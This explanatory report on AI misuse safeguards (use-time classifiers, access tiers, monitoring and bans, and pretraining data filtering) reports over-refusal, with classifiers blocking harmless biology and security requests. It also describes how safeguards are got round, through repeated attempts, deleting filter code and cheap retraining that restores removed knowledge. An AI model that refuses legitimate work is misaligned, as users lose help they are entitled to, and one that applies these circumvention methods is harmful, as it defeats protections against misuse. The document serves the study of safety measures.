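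Blocking the answers would not help either, because an applicant whose rejection is withheld still doesn't get an interview. Someone has to compare many decisions and then change the model or how the employer uses it. An employer can make that comparison at use time by keeping a log, so the weakness applies to screening one answer at a time, not to every use-time control.

Some misuse is equally hard to recognise from a single answer. Anderljung and Hazell discuss spear phishing, in which a scammer writes a message tailored to one victim. The message can closely resemble a legitimate marketing email, and the scam may be apparent only from the sender's other activity.

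### Hate speech on request and sexual images of real people

If a user asks for an antisemitic pamphlet and the model writes one, the output is toxic and the request is misuse. Developers could respond to the toxic content by cleaning the training data, or to the user's intention by restricting use. The evidence favours restricting use, because filtering training data has a less lasting effect on toxicity than on specialised knowledge, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also reports.

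The argument that a single failure could be disastrous is weak for hate speech. A bigot could write much the same hateful paragraph without a model, so one such output is far less serious than one set of weapon instructions. Most of the added danger comes from the volume a model can produce, and social networks can still remove the posts.

Some people have good reasons to ask a language model for hate speech. A guardrail that blocked all such requests would have stopped the ToxiGen researchers from building their dataset. A developer could block these requests by default and make exceptions for vetted researchers.

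Sexual images of real people made without their consent are a clear case of misuse. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report a steep rise in misuse incidents, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, including "nudification", which makes a clothed person appear naked. Developers already use a training-data remedy for sexual images. According to Anderljung and Hazell, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 also removed explicit material.

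There is some reason to expect this to work, because Friedrich and colleagues found that nudity, unlike hate, increased as the training data included more unsafe pictures. They didn't test images of real people, though, and a model might still combine a person's face with a body it has learned from other pictures.

Filters on image prompts have serious weaknesses. Anderljung and Hazell worried that they might block "breast stroke" but allow "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid", which produces a violent-looking picture. At the time, DALL-E 2 blocked requests for a picture of Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat. They expected prompt filters to produce many more false positives than true positives, though they expected classifiers to improve. A classifier that examines the finished picture avoids some of these errors. It cannot detect whether the person pictured consented,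 but a service can refuse to make explicit pictures of any real person.

Bengio and colleagues recommend shared filters for training data and better tools for detecting and labelling abusive images. They say that the science is comparatively mature and that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove.

These cases suggest choosing a remedy by asking whether a model needs particular examples to learn a harmful ability, and whether honest users need that ability too. The labels "toxicity" and "misuse" seem a poor guide to that choice.

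### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires a capability, uses it to cause harm, and faces a response. They generally prefer to intervene late in the chain, when people know more about what has happened. For example, an email provider can judge a message that someone has actually sent. They cite Microsoft and Google researchers who estimated that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in anti-spam technology.

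They argue for restricting the capability itself when later measures aren't enough, when the potential harm is large, or when a restriction barely affects honest use. Chemical weapons make a strong case, because defence is difficult and punishment may come after many deaths. With spear phishing, blocking the text would also block ordinary emails, so they suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating users who keep making them.

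To weigh misuse against honest use, they propose a calculation that amounts to:

(misuses ÷ honest uses) × (average harm ÷ average value) × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × (effect on misuse ÷ effect on honest use)

The true positive rate is the share of misuses the restriction catches, and each effect is the share of harm or value the restriction removes from the requests it blocks. If the result is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the value it removes from legitimate use.

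Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A guardrail catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 40,000 |
| Answered | 5 | about 9,959,900 |

Only about one in 422 blocked requests is malicious, although the guardrail classifies more than 99% of all requests correctly. In the earlier example of filtering web pages, about a third of the removed pages were toxic. The share is far smaller here because malicious requests are much rarer than toxic pages.

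Anderljung and Hazell calculate that the guardrail is worthwhile if the harm from the average malicious request would be more than 421 times the benefit of the average blocked honest request. That ratio is easy to accept for requests that could help start an epidemic, but not for requests for rude poems.

The threshold also depends on what happens to a blocked request. If the guardrail passes it to a weaker model, so that honest users lose only a fifth of the request's value while malicious users lose all of it, the threshold falls to about 84. But the calculation assumes that malicious users don't try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who makes 14 attempts has a more than 50% chance of success.

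### Classifiers on requests and answers

When a guardrail flags a request or an answer, the developer can show a warning, refuse, or redact part of the answer. Ji and colleagues also describe having a second model rewrite the request before the main model receives it.

The numbers in the example are close to those for an early guardrail at Anthropic. The company wrote rules about what its Claude models may help with, such as college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of chemical weapons. It then trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from those rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers lowered the success rate of test attacks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

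Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company measured this version's robustness on synthetic tests. Real attackers choose and adapt their own methods, so the guardrail might stop more or less than 95% of their attempts.

A newer version works in two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activity, which takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced that activity. A stronger classifier then examines only the suspicious exchanges, reading each request together with its answer. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation Claude Opus 4.0 requires. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system uses a fortieth of the computation of the baseline classifier, which reads every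 exchange in full.

An example with invented error rates shows why two stages help. Suppose the small classifier flags 99 of the 100 malicious requests and 5% of the honest ones. The stronger classifier then reads only about 500,000 of the 10 million requests. If it blocks 96% of the malicious requests it reads and 1% of the honest ones, the system stops 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 honest ones. Wrongful refusals fall to an eighth of the number in the earlier example, and the threshold for a worthwhile restriction falls from 421 to about 53.

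People paid or invited to attack the newer system made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a later and more capable model, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic gives no figures from the tests, so the tests do not provide an independent block rate.

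A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for specialists. If all 40,000 wrongful refusals in the example were among 200,000 requests about biology, a fifth of those requests would be wrongly refused, even though the overall rate was only 0.4%.

Anthropic accepted a burden of this kind when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and sent these to a less capable model. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but it later wrote that they had blocked almost all biology requests. An August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, mainly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional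 biology research.

The cybersecurity safeguards also became stricter for a time, flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging after an update in June. Anthropic said the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

Outside tests also found large costs to honest users. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to engage when they had to screen gene sequences for hazards:

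| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus 4.8 did, but nearly six times as many harmless sequences. A model that is better at telling the two apart can therefore refuse fewer harmless requests without giving up much protection. These refusal rates are much higher than Anthropic's 0.05% because all the requests concerned a sensitive subject, unlike most ordinary traffic. A refusal also doesn't show that the model recognised a toxin, and it doesn't help a biosecurity team that needs the sequence checked.

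Restrictions also make it harder to measure how capable a model is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about how the safeguards affected independent tests, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, where the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

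### Access tiers and identity checks

With one set of rules for everyone, a virologist faces the same restrictions as an anonymous stranger. Access tiers let a developer loosen the rules for people with a good reason to need more access. Laboratories that print DNA to order screen orders on a similar principle. Shevlane describes an early AI example in which OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3 as generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and prohibited others, such as spam. It considered sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

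The model behind Fable 5.2, which is generally available, also has a version for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the two versions are the same underlying model, but the safeguards on Fable 5.2 limit its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three tiers, which also cover some of the company's other models:

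| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, responding to attacks | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test a system | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of power grids and other critical systems | Organisations | 25 |

Individual applicants need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence of relevant work or qualifications. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other uses.

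OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier reduces refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, for approved individuals and organisations. The more capable GPT-6.2 Astra requires the Red tier, which is open only to approved organisations. Approval has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on for a request, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

An identity check can show who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do with an answer. A security tester may turn to crime, or a criminal may steal a tester's account. Anthropic therefore requires approved organisations to use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. Both companies say that approved users may still get refusals.

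Rules about who may use a model also depend on reliable checks of who is using it. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. The government had lifted the restrictions by June 30.

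Critics object that access tiers give AI companies too much power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm that is not approved may fall behind its competitors, and the AI companies also have a commercial interest in selling access.

Shevlane anticipated this objection and proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules. He also questioned whether releasing a model openly would distribute power more evenly. Open release would let everyone use the model without giving them a say in how others use it, and powerful organisations might benefit most. For example, an employee can't use AI to monitor their boss, even if the software is free.

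His reply shows that open release isn't automatically democratic, but it doesn't justify leaving the decisions to companies. Government involvement isn't a complete answer either, since the June order cut off every user.

### Rate limits, monitoring and bans

A rate limit caps how many requests one user can make in a given period. At 50 messages a day, a fraudster who wanted to generate half a million messages would need more than 27 years. With 1,000 accounts, the fraudster could finish in ten days, so rate limits work much better when identity checks make it hard to open new accounts. Rate limits offer little protection when one answer is enough to cause serious harm. Shevlane notes that they also hinder people who want to collect a model's answers and train a copy on them.

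Monitoring combines evidence from many requests. Suppose a provider uses the guardrail from the earlier example and reviews every account with at least three flagged requests. An honest user who makes 100 requests has only a 0.8% chance of being reviewed if the errors are independent, while a malicious user who makes ten harmful requests is almost certain to be reviewed. But errors are rarely independent, since a virologist may trigger the same false alarm every day. A rule based on repeated flags can therefore single out the honest specialists for whom the classifier already works worst.

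Monitoring also requires the provider to keep records of what people ask. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse, although some customers are exempt. Anderljung and Hazell add that detection often works best when its details are secret, just as speed cameras work better when drivers don't know where they are. But secrecy makes it harder for users to follow the rules or challenge a mistake.

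If monitoring reveals a violation, the provider can warn the user, limit the account or close it. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic removes users who persistently try to get around its safeguards. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites the company's figure of 1.45 million for the second half. In those six months, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans.

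Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed. This doesn't show how many bans were wrongful, because the number of appeals was less than 4% of the number of bans, and some innocent users probably opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing. The total number of bans is also a poor measure of misuse, because Anthropic closes accounts for other reasons too, such as using Claude from an unsupported region.

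### Models that anyone can download

Almost all these restrictions depend on the model running on the developer's computers, or on those of a company that agrees to enforce the rules. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't screen requests with classifiers or suspend the user's account. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

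Users can also undo a model's safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have altered thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Shevlane describes attempts to build controls into software that runs on a user's computer. For example, a developer can make a model depend on a secret key, or make it stop working properly if anyone changes its parameters. Shevlane thinks such controls are hard to make effective because the developer can't supervise what happens on someone else's machine.

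Publishing a model's parameters is also irreversible. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working. Developers can reduce this risk by offering a model only through their own service and studying how people use it before they publish the parameters.

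Open-weight models also limit what restrictions on closed models can achieve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are three to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the ability. If so, a guardrail on a closed model may keep a dangerous ability from someone for only a few months, until a downloadable model offers it. The delay can still be useful if it gives others time to repair software or prepare for an attack.

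Some restrictions outside AI still apply to people who use open-weight models. Anderljung and Hazell point out that designing a toxin isn't enough to cause harm, because someone also has to make it. Governments can control the ingredients, and companies that synthesise chemicals can screen orders, whichever model the customer used. This kind of protection is weaker against cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory.

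A developer who plans to publish a model's parameters can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by carefully selecting and filtering its training data. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

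## Removing a capability by filtering the training data

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text is meant to prevent misuse by changing the data a model learns from. In published tests, its effect has ranged from leaving a model with almost no knowledge of a subject to barely changing its scores.

### Models that never learned the subject

The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text with documents related to biological threats removed. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on background knowledge someone would need before attempting anything dangerous. The questions are harmless in themselves, so the researchers could be fairly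 open about their data and results.

The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model extracted about 6,000 key terms from 24,453 relevant scientific papers. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, assessed the full text of the rest. For example, a public-health page that names several pathogens while telling people to cover their coughs would reach the classifier, which should keep it. Because searching for words takes little computing power, filtering more than 400 million documents added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

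Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The strong filter removed every document with two or more terms from a word list, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the higher-quality ones. The weak filter did the same for the web text but used the classifier on the higher-quality text, where it removed only 5.0% of documents. The classifier cleared nearly half of the higher-quality documents that the word list had flagged, which suggests that the strong filter removes a lot of harmless science.

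The researchers asked the test questions in two forms. In the first, the prompt included four possible answers, and the model picked one. In the second, the prompt included only the question, and the researchers checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the second form. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the first form, although a post-training safeguard lowered those scores further.

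Filtering had little effect on general ability. *Deep Ignorance* reports no apparent overall loss outside biology, though EleutherAI's summary of the paper mentions a slight drop on the general knowledge test MMLU with the strong filter. The weak filter avoided most of that loss and was almost as effective on the biology questions, so it seems the better choice.

To simulate tampering with a downloaded model, the researchers trained the finished models on the same papers they had used to build the word list, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. A model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, regained the capability after much less retraining. Training on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it left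 the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

Three hundred million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of what the models were trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that such a run would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the right data. The paper treats this as the price of reversing the safeguard, but that is slightly too low because the filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the run.

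*Deep Ignorance* agrees that computing power is no obstacle but argues that data may be. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and the paper predicts that genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how good such a collection would have to be to restore the ability.

### Reading what it never learned

A model can use information in its prompt even if it learned none of it in training. The researchers tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

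Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstract. But no combination of defences worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Filtering has a serious weakness when an AI agent can search the web. A chatbot that answers questions about a paper adds little for a user who already has the paper and understands it. An agent that finds hundreds of papers, compares them and plans the next step could add much more, even if it learned nothing about the subject in training.

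The same weakness could be useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers. EleutherAI suggests letting everyone use the filtered model but giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests a similar arrangement, in which the public gets the filtered model and approved users get a fully capable one. Both proposals combine filtering the training data with the access tiers that developers already use against misuse.

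### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents is imprecise. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, but it learned some French because a few of those pages quoted French phrases. A filter that removed only pages written in French would have missed these phrases, and one that removed every page with a French phrase would have discarded a lot of useful English.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests a filter that works on individual tokens. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. In an article about a footballer's knee operation, for example, the filter would ideally remove the surgical details and keep the account of the match.

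Token filtering took two forms. In the first, the model still read the flagged tokens, but they didn't count towards the loss, so it never learned to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could worsen predictions of medical text as much as document filtering did, with less damage to predictions of biology text.

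The effect grew with model size. The researchers measured it by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, the unfiltered model would need about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's computation when documents were filtered and one seven-thousandth when tokens were removed.

These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the largest model trained without medical tokens would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 1/84 the size, with 21 million parameters. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 330 million parameters. The smallest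 model in the experiment had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the sizes tested. The evidence that the effect grows is stronger than the evidence for the exact number.

The largest filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about health in ordinary language, one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models' scores on other subjects hardly changed, except that token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology.

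The researchers also compared filtering with an unlearning method, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. At the largest model size, restoring the capability took 13 times as much retraining text after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* had found a much larger advantage for document filtering over post-training safeguards. The two experiments used different subjects, models and safeguards, so the size of that advantage remains uncertain.

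Token filtering also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also filters out more harmless text.

### OpenAI's biology filter

Filtering had much less effect on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reused an earlier filter to remove hazardous biosecurity text before pretraining, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not lower the biology scores.

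The two models performed similarly on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if filtering its training data had mattered, but it did no worse. Wallace and colleagues see one possible benefit, that attackers may not gain much by training the model on the removed text.

The result is weak evidence against filtering because halving the amount of text about a subject is very different from removing it. Suppose that a fact appears in several documents and the developer removes each relevant document with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that every copy of the fact disappears is:

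| Documents containing the fact | 50% of relevant documents removed | 80% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 95% |
| 20 | Less than 0.1% | 1% | 82% |

Removing half the documents would still leave about ten copies of a fact that appeared 20 times. A model may need more than one copy of a fact to learn it, so a filter can miss some copies but has to catch most of them. The comparison also provides little evidence about OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous text, because the known difference between the models was the halving of the biology datasets.

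### Moonshot's hacking filter

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its parameters. It removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the tasks the model practised in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills, as Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports. Moonshot tested the result by having models exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

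| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The cuts removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth of that gain, and doubled the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. A model that solves four in five such tasks is still a powerful tool for someone who can download it.

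Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the model on the existing Kimi K3 and removed security data only from later stages of training. The model could therefore have kept anything Kimi K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, so the test does not show what filtering from the start could have achieved.

Hacking may also be unusually hard to filter out. Maier reports that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the ability developed from security material mixed into its general training data and tasks. Defenders also need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this overlap as an unsolved problem for data filtering.

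Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a standard that depends on what closed models can already do. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filtered model matched a leading closed model from June 2026 in tests on three simulated computer networks, a level no open-weight model had reached before. Moonshot may have met its standard, but a model that meets it can still be very useful to attackers.

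### Protein models and the price of retraining

Maiwald and colleagues studied how easily someone could restore a missing ability. They used protein language models, which are trained to predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence. Scientists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

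As in the medical experiment, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The researchers measured how well each model's predictions about mutations correlated with the ranking from laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 from the smallest to the largest filtered model. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Larger models normally learn more about viruses, so they lose more when the viral data is removed.

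The loss was uneven, however. One family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's loss in filling in missing parts of viral proteins. Each model was trained only once, so some differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The researchers left out the cost of finding the data because most of the relevant sequences are public. The argument that scarce data will stop attackers therefore fails for these models, though it may hold for text about weapons.

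Restoring the ability took more computation in larger models, at least three times as much with 3 billion parameters as with 650 million. This suggests that filtering might protect much larger models better, but in the medical experiment the retraining needed became a smaller share of pretraining as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while the medical researchers gave larger models more. Neither team tested a model close to the size of today's leading language models.

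### Are facts harder to relearn than tendencies?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in August 2026, concludes from earlier experiments that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can create lasting safeguards. Filtering out narrow scientific topics, toxicity, or compliance with harmful requests does not. The likely explanation, which *Deep Ignorance* offers only as a suspicion, is that a model must learn technical facts from a small part of the training text but doesn't need such facts to be rude.

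If this is right, unrelated training should not restore missing facts, though it might restore a tendency. The available results fit this prediction. Training on Wikipedia didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores, but further training on harmless pictures made even Friedrich and colleagues' filtered image generator less safe. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on filtered web text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than models pretrained on unfiltered text.

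The filtered models could use the missing information as soon as abstracts in their prompts supplied it, which is further evidence that they lacked the facts rather than the ability to reason with them.

In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the model refused almost no unsafe requests after further training that rewarded compliance, and it kept its general abilities. Extra training in biology also raised its scores, but it remained well below human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. These results only suggest that a tendency is easier to change than a capability is to add, because the refusals came from post-training rather than a data filter, and troubleshooting would be hard for any model to learn.

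Filtering seems to affect refusals differently for toxic and medical text. Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. This can make it harder to teach the model to respond well. In the medical experiment, however, models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

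*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* explains that a model trained on filtered data only has to detect unfamiliar words in a question. The words in a toxic sentence also appear often in harmless text, so recognising toxicity requires a finer judgment. In line with this explanation, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. The benefit depended on the filtering method, though. Models trained on data from which whole medical documents had been removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

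None of these experiments compares facts and tendencies under the same conditions. The biology models had about four times as many parameters as Maini and colleagues' models. One team measured exam scores and the other measured compliance with harmful requests, so the amounts of retraining are not comparable.

The filters may also differ in quality. Technical papers use distinctive terms that a word list can catch, while toxicity classifiers miss hatred expressed in ordinary language. The effect of a biology filter might therefore last longer because the filter removes more of its target. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because even the strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried did not eliminate toxic output.

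A model can also learn some facts without reading them directly. In the artificial world of *Beyond Safe Data*, a model inferred which drugs caused harm from sentences listing their side effects. Maiwald and colleagues found something similar when they trained their largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. This training closed between a third and nearly two-thirds of the model's original gap in predicting mutations in viral proteins, depending on the test. Filtering is therefore weaker when the remaining data implies what was removed.

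A simple division between facts and tendencies doesn't easily explain the protein and Kimi results. Both filters targeted technical abilities, but one took few resources to undo and the other left most of the ability in place. How long the effect of filtering lasts probably depends on how much a model has to learn, how cleanly a developer can separate the relevant text from the rest, and how easily someone else can supply that text later.

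Toxicity is a poor target by all of these measures, because insults require little knowledge, use common words and are easy to find. Hacking requires a lot of knowledge, but much of it is mixed into ordinary programming. Dangerous biology looks more promising, if the most sensitive material is hard to obtain. A direct test would be to remove a technical subject from one copy of the training data and toxic text from another, pretrain identical models on the two copies, and measure how much retraining each one needs to match an unfiltered model.
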